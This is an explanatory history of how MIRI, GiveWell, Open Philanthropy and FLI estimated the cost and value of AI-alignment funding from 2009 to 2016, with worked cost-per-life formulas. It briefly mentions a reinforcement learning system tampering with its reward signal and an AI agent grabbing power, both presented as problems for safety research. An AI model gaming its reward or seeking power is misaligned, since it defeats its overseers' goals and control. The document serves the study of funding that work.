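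Another commenter suspected that the plan was to hire one philosopher of Yudkowsky's type and a team of mathematicians, and asked who would catch the philosopher's mistakes. The commenter thought that being unable to recruit a second such philosopher was reason enough not to build the team. If so, the right budget for a friendly AI team might be zero unless the institute could hire good enough staff.

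In the discussion of the whole series, one reader called for large-scale government funding. Another thought the institute's management would struggle to absorb more than about twice what it had. This was one person's impression, but it matches the strategic plan, whose upper level was also a doubling. Muehlhauser himself wrote that the institute, like many non-profits with less than $1 million a year, had struggled to attract top executives. But he also reported rapid progress over the previous nine months, including a donor database and an office where people worked together, and the institute should be able to absorb more money as its management improves.

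### Build it or publish it

In 2013 Muehlhauser moved the focus of the institute, now called MIRI, from strategy to technical research. He expected technical work to attract stronger thinkers and interest academics more. Other groups had also taken over the rationality training and much of the community-building. It was still unclear whether MIRI meant to build a friendly AI or help other people do it.

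On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky and two Stanford researchers met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to argue about this. The researchers were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published an edited 62-page transcript. Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should be thinking mainly about its own friendly AI or about "public goods", meaning research that anybody could use. Nobody put a budget on either, but their arguments have fairly clear implications for cost.

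Yudkowsky summarized the mission as "just go do it". He had never had much hope of approaching an AI project thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and handing over results that would make its system safe. He thought safety had to be part of the design from the beginning. The builders did not have to work at MIRI, but they would have to be far more worried than the people running any existing AI project. He expected about 10% of the work to be specifying what the AI should value, and 90% to be building the rest of the AI so that it kept those values as it improved itself.

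On that estimate, whoever builds a friendly AI pays for almost the whole AI. If working out its values took $10 million, the full project would cost $100 million. Keeping the project secret would also be expensive. Muehlhauser explained that people could use knowledge about friendly AI to build an ordinary, dangerous one, so the team might have to do much of its work in private, without free help from outsiders. Muehlhauser also raised the objection that the team would have to finish before everybody else, and called it quite reasonable to ask how a team at a non-profit could do that.

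Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself. He thought Friendly AI needed to become a field like string theory, with many brilliant academics working on it independently. That would cost MIRI much less, though the total cost to the world would perhaps be much higher. If 500 academics worked on the problem at $200,000 a year each, their universities and funders would spend $100 million a year, while MIRI's own budget might still be $1 million. A donor who looked only at MIRI's accounts would see about 1% of what the research cost.

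The second route's cost to MIRI depends on how much work MIRI must do before academics can take over. Amodei and Steinhardt thought a clear description in English would be enough, since academics can turn a problem into mathematics once they understand it. Yudkowsky regarded people who could do that as miracles. According to a summary of the disagreements in MIRI (2014), he thought MIRI would have to get a problem 50% or 80% solved before handing it to anyone else. If he was right, outsiders would save MIRI at most half the cost of each problem.

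His example was the "Löbian obstacle", a difficulty in mathematical logic that arises when a system tries to trust the reasoning of a successor as powerful as itself. Yudkowsky estimated that stating the problem was about half the total work. He also said, to Steinhardt's surprise, that it might not be an obstacle to AI at all, but he valued it because it was precise enough for other people to work on. A programme that depends on outside labour may therefore end up paying for the problems that are easiest to hand over, which may not be the most important ones.

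Steinhardt did not accept that safety had to come first in the design. He thought that the more technical safety work people do, the later in an AI's development they can add safety. Including it from the start would require less technical work but much more effort to persuade builders. On his view, MIRI could partly choose whether to spend its money on mathematics or on persuasion.

Karnofsky would also have delayed much of the spending. He expected better AI tools to make the hard philosophical problems easier, perhaps by orders of magnitude, and found it strange to attack them with pure theory before those tools existed. Yudkowsky replied that AI might develop too fast for anyone to use the tools in time, and that it might not be possible to make an AI both very helpful with these problems and safe. He guessed that a system that answered questions without having goals of its own would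 need fifty more years of work than friendly AI. On Karnofsky's view, early research was poor value because the same results would cost far less later, but on Yudkowsky's view, waiting might leave too little time to get them.

Yudkowsky could imagine eminent AI researchers getting something like a $100 million project by telling politicians that AI would fend off terrorists, but he was less sure that anyone could explain friendly AI to politicians. Karnofsky strongly disagreed. He thought powerful people would readily support caution once they heard that a technology had military implications.

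### Five targets in 2015

MIRI was still raising fairly small sums at the time of this meeting. *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (MIRI, 2013) reports that a drive that ended that August, about ten weeks before the meeting, raised $400,000, the most MIRI had ever raised in one drive. *2014 Summer Matching Challenge* (MIRI, 2014) lists two new friendly AI researchers, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who had already written or co-written four papers and reports since March. The 2014 drive again raised a little over $400,000 (MIRI, 2014), plus 850,000 units of a new cryptocurrency that MIRI left out of the total because nobody knew what they would be worth.

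By the summer of 2015 the subject had become much more respectable. Nick Bostrom had published his book *Superintelligence*, leading researchers had signed an open letter on making AI safe, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, was distributing $10 million to dozens of research groups, including MIRI. Soares now ran MIRI. For its summer fundraiser, MIRI (2015) told donors what it would do at five levels of funding, rather than setting one goal, and let them decide how fast it grew.

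| Target | What MIRI planned to do with it |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Keep all current work going and hire one to three more researchers |
| $500,000 | Expand to about ten core researchers, with side projects such as hiring one or two type theorists |
| $1.5 million | Employ someone to recruit top mathematicians worldwide, and offer more competitive jobs |
| $3 million | Strengthen basic operations, run conferences, retreats and programming tournaments, and build up reserves |
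| $6 million | Start several research groups that would approach alignment from very different angles |

Anyone interested in plans beyond $6 million could write to Soares. He also made the appeal to effective altruists in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (Soares, 2015).

MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) gives more detail about the cheaper levels. MIRI had three core researchers and the money to hire two more. The first target would bring the core team to between six and eight, and the second to about ten, which MIRI thought was the most it could reach in the near term without a major increase in recruiting. The type theorists would build software for studying programs that reason about programs like themselves, so that researchers could test some of their ideas in code instead of on a whiteboard. MIRI also wanted to pay the summer salaries of professors who worked with its staff.

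These targets were for a single fundraiser, unlike the extra $500,000 a year in the 2011 plan. At the first three levels, MIRI wanted to keep a twelve-month "runway", enough money to continue for a year without further donations. Hiring a researcher at, say, $100,000 a year would mean adding $100,000 to its reserves, which donors would then have to replace every year. The largest target, $6 million, might therefore have been enough to start several new groups but not to keep them going. It was also about the size of the "several million dollars per year" that the institute had mentioned in 2011, but the earlier figure was for building a friendly AI, while the 2015 target was for research into how one might be built.

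The targets also show more about MIRI's room for more funding than the 2011 plan did. In February 2011 its staff had no immediate plans for more money, and the plan that August covered at most an extra $500,000 a year. Now they could describe uses for $6 million, twelve times the institute's annual spending at the time of Karnofsky's interview. But the descriptions become vaguer as the sums rise. MIRI gave the number of researchers for only the first two of the five targets, and at $3 million it still planned to experiment with how to build an effective research team.

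MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) put the total at $543,373 on the last morning. *Our summer fundraising drive is complete!* (MIRI, 2015) gives the final figure as $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400. The drive was MIRI's largest to that point, when it had no grants from Open Philanthropy, and raised $163 more than the Singularity Institute's gross receipts for all of 2009.

That was enough for the second target, but MIRI's hiring was closer to what it had planned for the first. During the drive Jessica Taylor started work and MIRI announced three more researchers, Andrew Critch, Mihály Bárász and Scott Garrabrant, which would make a team of seven. Bárász then put off joining until 2016. The type theory project began with an intern. This does not prove that MIRI had run out of candidates, since it may have filled more places later, but it had warned that a team of more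 than ten would require much more recruiting. The third target would have paid for someone to do that recruiting, but the drive ended $868,043 short of it.

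## Estimating what a dollar buys, 2009 to 2017

In the closing talk of the 2009 Singularity Summit, Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, estimated how much good a dollar could do. This was more than a year before GiveWell asked the institute what it would do with more money. Salamon complained that people act from habit, or from a role such as "doctor", without working out how to get what they want. She wanted them to write down rough numbers and base their choices on them.

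The New Atlantis (2009), an American magazine that covered the talk live and unfavorably, gives two of her inputs: a 7% risk from AI and about 7 billion lives affected. Multiplying them gives 490 million expected deaths, which is the average number of deaths across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Salamon estimated that $100 of funding, or half a day of somebody's time, would save something like 800 lives, which is about eight lives per dollar, or 12.5 cents per life. A reader later quoted her on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, alongside a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011). Also in 2011, GiveWell estimated that VillageReach, a health charity, would save lives for under $1,000 each, so Salamon's cost per life was up to 8,000 times lower.

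With 490 million lives at stake, saving eight lives per dollar implies that each dollar lowers the risk by about 1.1 in a billion, or $87,500 per basis point. If every dollar did as much as the first, $61 million would remove the whole 7% risk, though Salamon was not trying to estimate the cost of a solution. Nobody in 2009 could measure how much a dollar lowered the risk, and the estimate depends far more on that number than on the world's population.

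One LessWrong reader thought any back-of-the-envelope calculation with such an answer was probably wrong. Another, Peter Wildeford, said he would be giving his money to the institute if the figure was true. Salamon had warned her audience not to trust the calculation too much, and to redo it more carefully if the stakes looked high. But she also called the bargain robust, and thought the figure would fall only about tenfold if powerful AI arrived more slowly. Muehlhauser later said he didn't think it was nearly that robust. By then Salamon agreed, saying the issue looked more complicated than it had in 2009 and her estimate of what a donation achieves was lower, though still high.

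It was not even clear whether a donation would help or do harm. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, which Salamon's talk inspired, gave a 20% chance to a world where intelligence is conceptually clean and AI improves fast, and 60% to one where it is messy and slow. The expected benefits of working on the two were about equal, but the right action in one world could do damage in the other. For example, discouraging all work on messy AI might leave people unprepared if AI turned out to be messy. A donation that helps in the first world may therefore do slight harm in the second, and a calculation based only on the first will overstate the return.

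### A hundred good papers

In 2011 some participants at a "Rationality Minicamp" spent an evening on the same question and produced a formula that others could examine piece by piece. One of them published it on LessWrong as *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*. In their model, a single researcher, drawn at random from the field, has the key insight that leads to AI, and humanity's survival depends on whether that researcher takes safety seriously. Donors therefore pay to persuade researchers, by funding good papers on safety in the journals they read.

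The formula needs three numbers. *A* is the risk from AI, which the post puts at 10%. *R* is the share of researchers who do not yet take safety seriously but would after 100 good papers, which it puts at 30%. *C* is the cost of a paper, for which it uses the full cost of employing a graduate student for a year, $100,000. Then:

risk reduction per dollar = A × R ÷ (100 × C) = 0.1 × 0.3 ÷ $10,000,000 = 3 in a billion

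In this estimate, $10 million pays for the 100 papers, which persuade 30% of the field and lower the risk from 10% to 7%. Each basis point of risk reduction therefore costs about $33,000, less than half of Salamon's figure. With 7 billion people alive, each dollar saves 21 lives in expectation. The post gives "a little over two", which is too low by a factor of ten.

Halving *A* or *R*, or doubling *C*, halves the result, so the number that could be most wrong matters most. There was at least some evidence for *C*. According to a commenter, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, estimated that a two-year postdoctoral post cost about $200,000, which is the same annual rate. The commenter guessed that only one in two or three of FHI's hires did strong work relevant to existential risk, which would double or triple the real cost. The institute's 2012 price list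 suggested a lower cost, with a commissioned paper listed at $20,000.

No evidence supported *R*. A reader asked whether anyone had ever changed the prevailing view in an academic discipline by paying for a batch of papers, and the only example offered was the tobacco industry's funding of research. Another reader could not see what an eleventh paper would add after ten on the dangers of AI. The reply was that papers could convey the message indirectly, for instance by analysing whether a particular kind of goal system stays stable. The formula also spreads the 30% evenly over the 100 papers, although the fifth might persuade nobody and the fiftieth a great many. Because it gives the average return on a $10 million campaign, a donor with $1,000 would need to know whether the other $9,999,000 would be raised.

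*R* also has a second role, because the formula treats persuading a researcher as the same thing as making that researcher's AI safe. Yudkowsky objected that a researcher who could have built an AI does not become able to build a friendly one just by becoming concerned about it. That may take completely different technology, and the researcher may not be good enough to develop it. In that case, persuasion can at most get the researcher to stop, which delays the AI until the next person has the same idea. Yudkowsky wrote that if caring were enough, he would be putting nearly all his effort into publicity and academia instead of trying to assemble a team.

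Several readers thought that he undervalued persuasion. They argued that universities contain far more clever people than the institute could ever hire, and that some of them would work on friendliness once convinced. This is a good reply, but the money would then pay for persuasion, and the benefit would come from research that the converts do later at someone else's expense. The formula has no term for how much research they would do or whether it would succeed.

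Guy Srinivasan, another reader, estimated the missing steps. He thought other researchers would probably have the same insight within a few years, so a careful first discoverer would mostly gain a delay, worth about a tenth of what the model assumed. He then guessed that perhaps 2% of the converts would have a 50% chance of making their concern count, 10% would have a 10% chance, and the remaining 88% about a 1% chance. The average is about 3%, which cuts the result by another factor of thirty.

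Someone else asked why the risk should be 10% rather than 0.000001%, in which case donors would do better to build wells in Africa. The table shows how each change affects the corrected figure of 21 lives per dollar.

| Assumption changed | Lives per dollar | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 5 cents |
| Only one hire in two or three does relevant work | 7 to 10 | 10 to 14 cents |
| A careful discoverer mostly gains a delay | 2.1 | 48 cents |
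| Most converts cannot act on their concern | 0.7 | $1.43 |
| Both of Srinivasan's cuts together | 0.07 | $14 |
| The risk is 0.000001% instead of 10% | 0.000002 | $476,000 |

The post had claimed that this was an extraordinarily good deal unless there was a further penalty factor of at least a thousand, which its author could not find. Srinivasan, who was sympathetic to the project, found a factor of three hundred with quick guesses. A commenter who had also been at the camp pointed out that companies and armies under competitive pressure will trade safety for speed, so the first to succeed is more likely than average to be reckless. The model picks the first to succeed at random, so it overstates the chance of a safe outcome. He added that the same optimistic assumptions inflate the odds for a friendly AI team at the institute, so the criticism also applied to Yudkowsky's preferred way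 of spending the money.

A commenter who had been involved stressed that a couple of participants had drafted the model and that it was not the institute's. The commenter also stressed that persuading 30% of researchers would improve safety by far less than 30%.

The thread also contains some evidence of how reliably donations produced papers. In 2010 the institute had asked donors to fund a list of papers. By the following year several had a place at a conference or in a book, but a journal had cancelled the special issue meant for two others, and an outside author had never delivered another. A commenter blamed the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. One sceptic promised at least $10 for every peer-reviewed paper on the subject and doubted he would have to pay even once in fifty years.

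### When a big stake settles nothing

Even after a three-hundredfold cut, $14 per life is a remarkably low price. Such estimates generally come out low because they multiply a probability by 7 billion lives, and almost any probability a person would think to write down then gives a low cost per life. Holden Karnofsky had been arguing since 2010 that this was a reason to distrust the method.

In the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he said that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the numbers. His objection was to "Pascal's mugging", a term he reserved for cases where he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low, yet the size of the stake seemed to oblige him to pay.

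Suppose that $1,000 given to a health charity reliably saves one life, and that the same $1,000 given to an AI project has a tiny chance of saving 7 billion. If that chance is one in a billion, the AI project saves seven expected lives and is better than the charity. If it is one in a trillion, the AI project saves 0.007 expected lives and is about 140 times worse. Someone who cannot tell one in a billion from one in a trillion therefore cannot use the calculation to decide where to give. Karnofsky suspected that such people choose a probability that is too high, because human brains are not built to assign low enough probabilities to vague stories.

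Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later worked at Open Philanthropy, gave the best reply in that discussion by comparing giving to voting. A voter in an American swing state has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody thinks the voter is being mugged. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save 70 million expected lives, counting only people already alive, and he thought this more important than a good election result. So a 1 in 10 million chance of achieving that cut, equivalent to reducing the risk by one in a billion, should not count as a mugging either. He found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could do that much.

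Beckstead was arguing for a threshold, not making a best estimate. Still, Salamon's figures imply that a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk would cost 88 cents, while Beckstead spoke of a lifetime's giving for the same result. Both took the risk seriously, and the gap between their figures suggests how little anyone knew.

He also argued that people can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it is above some minimum. A person with no idea how the copper market will do in thirty years may be confident that the odds of a boom are at least one in a thousand. Karnofsky accepted that anyone sure the institute had more than a 0.01% chance of success should reach a different conclusion from his, but he was not comfortable putting its chance above any threshold. It also seemed to him that the arguments he heard for such charities would be equally good whatever the facts about the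 charity, its staff or the state of the world. Salamon's two reported inputs fit this description, since neither is about the institute.

Karnofsky's 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* turned from the method to the institute itself. He had previously assumed that his doubts might be a layman's misunderstandings, but after many conversations he no longer did. Even if the institute designed an AI with a "friendly" goal, had a formal argument that it was safe and got 100 of the world's best-qualified people to check the argument, he put the chance that switching it on would end in disaster at more than 90%. Nobody would be able to test the AI first, and he quoted another LessWrong writer, Wei Dai, to note that cryptographers have decades of practice at proving systems secure and still find that the proofs were wrong or relied on a bad definition of security.

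On that view, perfect success in the institute's research would have less than a one in ten chance of saving the world. To account for this, the estimated benefits in the 2009 and 2011 models would have to be divided by another factor of ten or more. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90%, so it is no better grounded than Salamon's 7%, but it applies to a step that the formula leaves out.

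His second objection was that the research might not be needed. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides what to do. A very capable AI could work the same way, as a "tool" that reports which action would score best, whereas an "agent" would take that action itself. He expected such tools to make early theoretical work poor value, as he did at the 2013 meeting. He also argued that a programmer who skipped the tool stage and launched an agent to grab power would already be ignoring ordinary caution, and so would be unlikely to apply a theory of friendliness.

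In 2011 he had tried out the idea of a tool AI on Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype and supported the institute. In the exchange, which GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn granted that later developments might make the institute's work moot. But he still put the probability of a sudden leap in AI this century "in double digits", and suggested that people who disagreed should spend a day comparing their evidence. Dario Amodei then raised the possibility that Google or Facebook would have insights within a few years that changed people's view of intelligent systems.

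Karnofsky also thought that the institute's focus on agents might make a catastrophe more likely. This is the most damaging objection for an estimate of return, because if a donation raises the risk, it does more harm the more is at stake. He concluded that, given the institute's finances at the time, withholding money probably served its mission better than giving it. He was judging additional donations rather than all funding, since he found the case for the institute having some money stronger than the case for it having as much as it did.

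As in 2011, the institute's leading members agreed with Karnofsky that the size of the stakes was not reason enough to donate. Muehlhauser, who read the critique before publication, commented that most of its complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in writing. He also said he would leave if he stopped believing that the institute could turn money into lower risk. By September both he and Yudkowsky had published replies. The two sides still disagreed about whether the chance of success was large enough to estimate. Karnofsky still disliked fine calculation in 2014, when he told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* that even drawing a sharp line between global catastrophes and existential ones was "too much precision".

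### Problems of unknown difficulty

In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at FHI, asked what a reasonable person should believe about a problem when they have almost no idea how hard it is, rather than guessing what a hundred papers would do. His examples in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* include building an economical fusion reactor, settling the mathematical Goldbach conjecture and writing down a concrete description of human values. People do not know how hard these problems are even to an order of magnitude. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but people can work out roughly what it would take.

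He represented this ignorance with a probability distribution. He assigned a probability to the total spending needed falling between a low and a high figure, and assumed it was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude within that range. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the problem needs between $10 million and $100 billion, each of the four orders of magnitude in that range gets 12.5%. There is then a 12.5% chance that the problem needs between $10 million and $100 million, and the same chance that it needs between $10 billion and $100 billion. The other 50% covers the possibility that the problem is impossible or costs more than $100 billion.

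Logarithms count orders of magnitude. The distance from *y* to the amount spent so far, *x*, is ln(x/y), and the whole range is ln(z/y). The chance that spending *x* is enough is therefore *p* times the fraction of the range already covered:

P(solved by x) = p × ln(x/y) ÷ ln(z/y)

This is zero when *x* equals *y* and reaches *p* when *x* equals *z*. The return on the next dollar is the slope of this curve. Since the slope of ln(x) is 1/x, and everything else is constant, the result is:

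extra chance of success per dollar = p ÷ (x × ln(z/y))

In the example, ln(z/y) is ln(10,000), or about 9.2. When the world has spent $100 million, another dollar adds 0.5 ÷ ($100 million × 9.2), or about 5.4 in ten billion, and another $1 million adds about 0.05 percentage points. When the world has spent $1 billion, another $1 million adds a tenth as much.

| Already spent | Chance that this was enough | Added by the next $1 million | Cost of the next percentage point |
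|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0% | 0.5 points | $2 million |
| $100 million | 12.5% | 0.05 points | $20 million |
| $1 billion | 25% | 0.005 points | $200 million |
| $10 billion | 37.5% | 0.0005 points | $2 billion |

The next percentage point always costs about a fifth of the total spent so far, and each doubling of that total adds 3.8 points. These chances are estimated before any work begins. If the first $100 million fails, a donor should adjust them, because 12.5 of the original 100 points have been ruled out. Dividing by the remaining 87.5% raises the return on the next $1 million slightly, from 0.054 to 0.062 points. The same adjustment lowers the chance that the problem is solvable within the range from 50% to 43%.

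Other ways of modelling ignorance give the same pattern. In replies to readers, Cotton-Barratt cited Benja Fallenstein and a co-author named Mennen for a fuller defence of the Pareto distribution. Under this distribution, if a problem is still unsolved, a 1% increase in total spending always has the same chance of solving it. The return on a dollar is therefore again inversely proportional to the total already spent.

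*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) uses the chance of success to derive a formula for the expected benefit per dollar. The formula resembles a rule of thumb that GiveWell and the careers charity 80,000 Hours were already using, which scores a cause on its importance, tractability and neglectedness. As *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains, one can define these three factors so that their product is always the marginal impact of a dollar, but the definition alone cannot predict anything. Cotton-Barratt's model specifies what the definition leaves open. Neglectedness is 1/x, tractability is p ÷ ln(z/y), and importance is the value of a solution.

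To compare this with the earlier estimates, suppose that the risk from AI is 10% and that a solution would remove all of it. At $100 million of past spending, a dollar then saves 0.38 expected lives, or one life for $2.60. At $10 billion, the price per life is $260. These figures are still startling, and Karnofsky's complaint about murky probabilities applies to *p* as much as to anything in the 2011 formula. But the model gives a reason for the price to rise as the field grows, whereas in Salamon's calculation and in the hundred papers every dollar does the same amount of good.

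### Where the range comes from

Both *y* and *z* are assumptions rather than facts about alignment. One might set *y* at roughly what people have already spent without success, and *z* at the most anyone could imagine a society paying. The $100 billion in the example is four to five times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Someone who used climate policy as the comparison might choose $100 trillion, which would make the range seven orders of magnitude wide. With *p* still at 0.5 and $100 million already spent, the next $1 million would then add 0.03 percentage points instead of 0.05. Working with logarithms is attractive because even a thousandfold increase in *z* reduces the return by less than half.

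But it makes little sense to widen the range without raising *p*. Someone who had ruled out a cost above $100 billion, and now allows for one, should also think the problem more likely to be solvable somewhere in the range. If the three new orders of magnitude get 12.5% each, like the old ones, *p* rises to 87.5% and the return does not change. The estimate depends on one judgement, the chance *q* that the problem gets solved during the next tenfold increase in spending. The formula becomes *q* ÷ (*x* × ln 10), without *y* or *z*.

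The assumption that *q* is the same everywhere is much harder to defend than the choice of endpoints, because people who knew the field in 2014 had views about what kind of problem alignment was. Suppose a donor gives a 30% probability to alignment being a piece of mathematics that a small team could finish for under $100 million, 16% to it being a vast engineering job costing at least $10 billion, and only 2% to each order of magnitude in between. The total is still 50%, but at $1 billion the next $1 million adds less than 0.001 points, about a sixth of what the even spread gives. Spending in the middle of the range is nearly wasted unless it continues to $10 billion. A donor with no such views should probably use the even spread, but that choice would reflect the donor's ignorance, not evidence that *q* is constant.

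The return is inversely proportional to *x*, the amount already spent, so a tenfold error in *x* produces a tenfold error in the answer. The value of *x* depends on what counts as work on the problem, though it looks like the one solid number in the estimate. By 2014 the people who described themselves as working on friendly AI had spent only millions of dollars. If decades of work in logic, decision theory and ordinary machine learning also count, the total is in the billions. In the example, $1 million buys half a percentage point if *x* is $10 million, and a thousandth of that if *x* is $10 billion. Advocates of AI safety usually use the narrow count, which makes their case look better.

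The model also assumes a single problem that is either solved or not. Cotton-Barratt agreed in his replies that this is not always a good model. He proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for whole research fields, arguing that where there are many disparate problems, total benefits tend to grow with the logarithm of the resources, at least over a reasonable range. The law suits fields where each solved problem is useful on its own, as in much of medicine.

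Alignment may not be such a field. Suppose that safety requires solving three independent problems, each certain to be solvable and each with its own budget. Suppose also that the cost of solving each is spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over the same four orders of magnitude. Increasing each budget from $10 million to $100 million raises the chance of solving any given problem from zero to 25%, but the chance of solving all three only to 1.6%. The next tenfold increase adds 11 percentage points to the chance of solving all three, and the one after that adds 30. Because each increase adds more than the last, an early donor who looked only at the first would give up too soon.

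A donor considering MIRI also has to adjust the estimate for the whole field to fit one organisation. If MIRI's research is half as useful per dollar as the field's average, the donor should halve the return. If most of the field is pursuing the wrong approaches and MIRI is not, the donor should multiply it several times. The formula does not include this adjustment because it treats all spending as equally good. In 2017 the Oxford Prioritisation Project, which compared charities to choose where to donate, built a quantitative model of MIRI.

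### Work that has to wait its turn

The timing of spending doesn't matter in the model, so $100 million in one year counts the same as $5 million a year for twenty years. Research rarely works that way, because some questions only become clear once earlier ones have been answered, and students take years to train.

A mild version of this problem matters little for an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Suppose that progress over a fixed period grows with the square root of the money, so that four times the budget gives twice the progress, and that the even spread applies to the progress required. The logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm, so the return on the next dollar is half of what the simple formula gives.

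A strict sequence is much worse. If a solution takes ten steps, each step needs at least two years and none can start before the last is finished, no budget will produce it in under twenty years. If AI is due in fifteen years, extra money achieves nothing unless some of it buys a delay or a way to shorten the steps. If AI is due in thirty, money could help a great deal, and more of it is useful early than late, but the formula gives the same answer as it does for fifteen.

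The deadline also changes which *x* a donor should use. Cotton-Barratt stressed that the value of extra work depends on the difference between what would happen with it and without it. If others will spend $10 billion on the problem before the answer is needed, then $1 million given today, when the total is $100 million, mostly brings forward work that somebody would have paid for later. The gift then improves the chance of a solution arriving in time by only as much as the last $1 million before the deadline, about 0.0005 points. If AI arrives while the total is still near $100 million, the same gift adds 0.05 points.

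Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely should average them, which gives about 0.03 points, nearly all of it from the early case. Donors who are unsure when AI will arrive therefore have reason to focus on early arrival, even if they think it less likely. But if the work must be done in a strict sequence of steps, early arrival would leave no time to finish it. The formula therefore gives its highest estimate per dollar in the case where it is the least reliable guide to whether the money can be used in time.

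In his guide to the series, *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, Cotton-Barratt claims substantial progress on the question but does not claim to have settled all of it. Anyone using the model for alignment still has to supply the chance of success within the next tenfold increase in spending, how much spending already counts, and the total that others will have spent by the deadline.

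## How large philanthropists set the size of their grants, 2015 to 2022

In January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial, while MIRI was still raising a few hundred thousand dollars at a time. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk that Musk advised, announced that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to related work in economics, law, ethics and policy. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran the programme, and first had to find out who would do such work if paid.

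Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, reported that 37 teams, chosen from almost 300 proposals, would share about $7 million over three years. Carrier Management (2015), republishing Bloomberg's report, put the number of applicants above 300. About one in eight succeeded, and the average award was $190,000, or $63,000 a year. The 2011 model of what papers achieve used a cost of $100,000 a year for one graduate student, so many of the grants probably covered only part of one person's time.

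The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had planned to award about $6 million in this round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which roughly accounts for the difference between the planned and final totals. Open Philanthropy's staff had worked closely with FLI during the submission and review of proposals, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. The total therefore depended on what two donors offered and which proposals the reviewers liked, and setting it didn't require a view on what solving alignment would cost.

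### Open Philanthropy's case for AI

In 2012 Karnofsky thought that withholding money from the Singularity Institute would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving it money. In 2016 he wanted AI risk to be one of Open Philanthropy's main priorities. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he judged the cause on its importance, neglectedness and tractability.

He thought there was at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expected the results to be good on the whole, but he worried about misuse and about accidents, in which a capable system pursues a goal its makers did not intend. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, since people would take precautions, but the stakes were high enough for a modest probability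 to matter. As for neglectedness, he knew of no other private funder on Musk's scale, and Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a new non-profit AI company.

Tractability had long been his biggest doubt. He used to think AI methods would change so much before the danger arrived that early technical work would be irrelevant. That argument is weaker if the danger might arrive within 20 years. Conversations with researchers had also persuaded him that there were concrete problems to work on, such as how to prevent a reinforcement learning system from tampering with its reward signal. Even if none of the work proved useful, it would leave more technically trained people thinking about the risk.

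The case did not include a budget. Karnofsky called it a larger bet than the organisation was making on its other causes that year, but mainly a bet of senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. His staff had asked 35 AI researchers to talk, and 25 did. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, though a few well-known researchers whom they suspected of scepticism declined. Karnofsky saw few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones that his staff could investigate quickly. Because Open Philanthropy had more money than things to spend it on, it could decide how much was right for each grantee without setting a total.

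### How small the field was

For comparison with these grants, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (February 2017) puts the whole field's annual spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, with a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute accounted for nearly all of the 2014 spending. Tegmark overlooked both institutes, which were small enough to miss, when he told Bloomberg that FLI's grants were the first investment in anything other than making AI more intelligent.

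The narrow count of past spending covers organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. It includes strategy and outreach as well as technical research. It leaves out mainstream computer science on verifying and controlling software, some of which might turn out to help, because nobody could easily judge its relevance or find its budgets.

The figures also count grant money in the year it was spent, not the year it was announced. The count assumes that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, because universities take months to pass on a grant. On that schedule, grantees spent about $2.6 million of the $7 million in 2016.

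The industry figures are the weakest part of the count. DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of them just hired, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps one each. The count includes $300,000 for each of them, covering computing and overheads as well as pay. A researcher who left a poorly funded non-profit for OpenAI could therefore add about ten times as much to the field's measured spending as before, without doing any more work. Some of the growth after 2014 came from such moves. The 2017 forecast is "a very loose guess" about how fast new centres would hire, made without asking the centres.

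### Four grants to MIRI

MIRI was the largest technical group in the count, with seven research fellows and a budget of about $1.75 million. It was also the grantee Open Philanthropy found hardest to evaluate, because few people outside MIRI understood its research well enough to judge it, and those who did tended to be friends or former colleagues.

For the first grant, in 2016, Open Philanthropy used a process similar to academic peer review. MIRI submitted five recent results it considered noteworthy, chosen partly to show what its newer staff could do. Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, divided the four written papers among themselves, with two reading each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed the papers as outsiders. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand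 the research agenda. Everyone on Open Philanthropy's side then met for a day to compare impressions.

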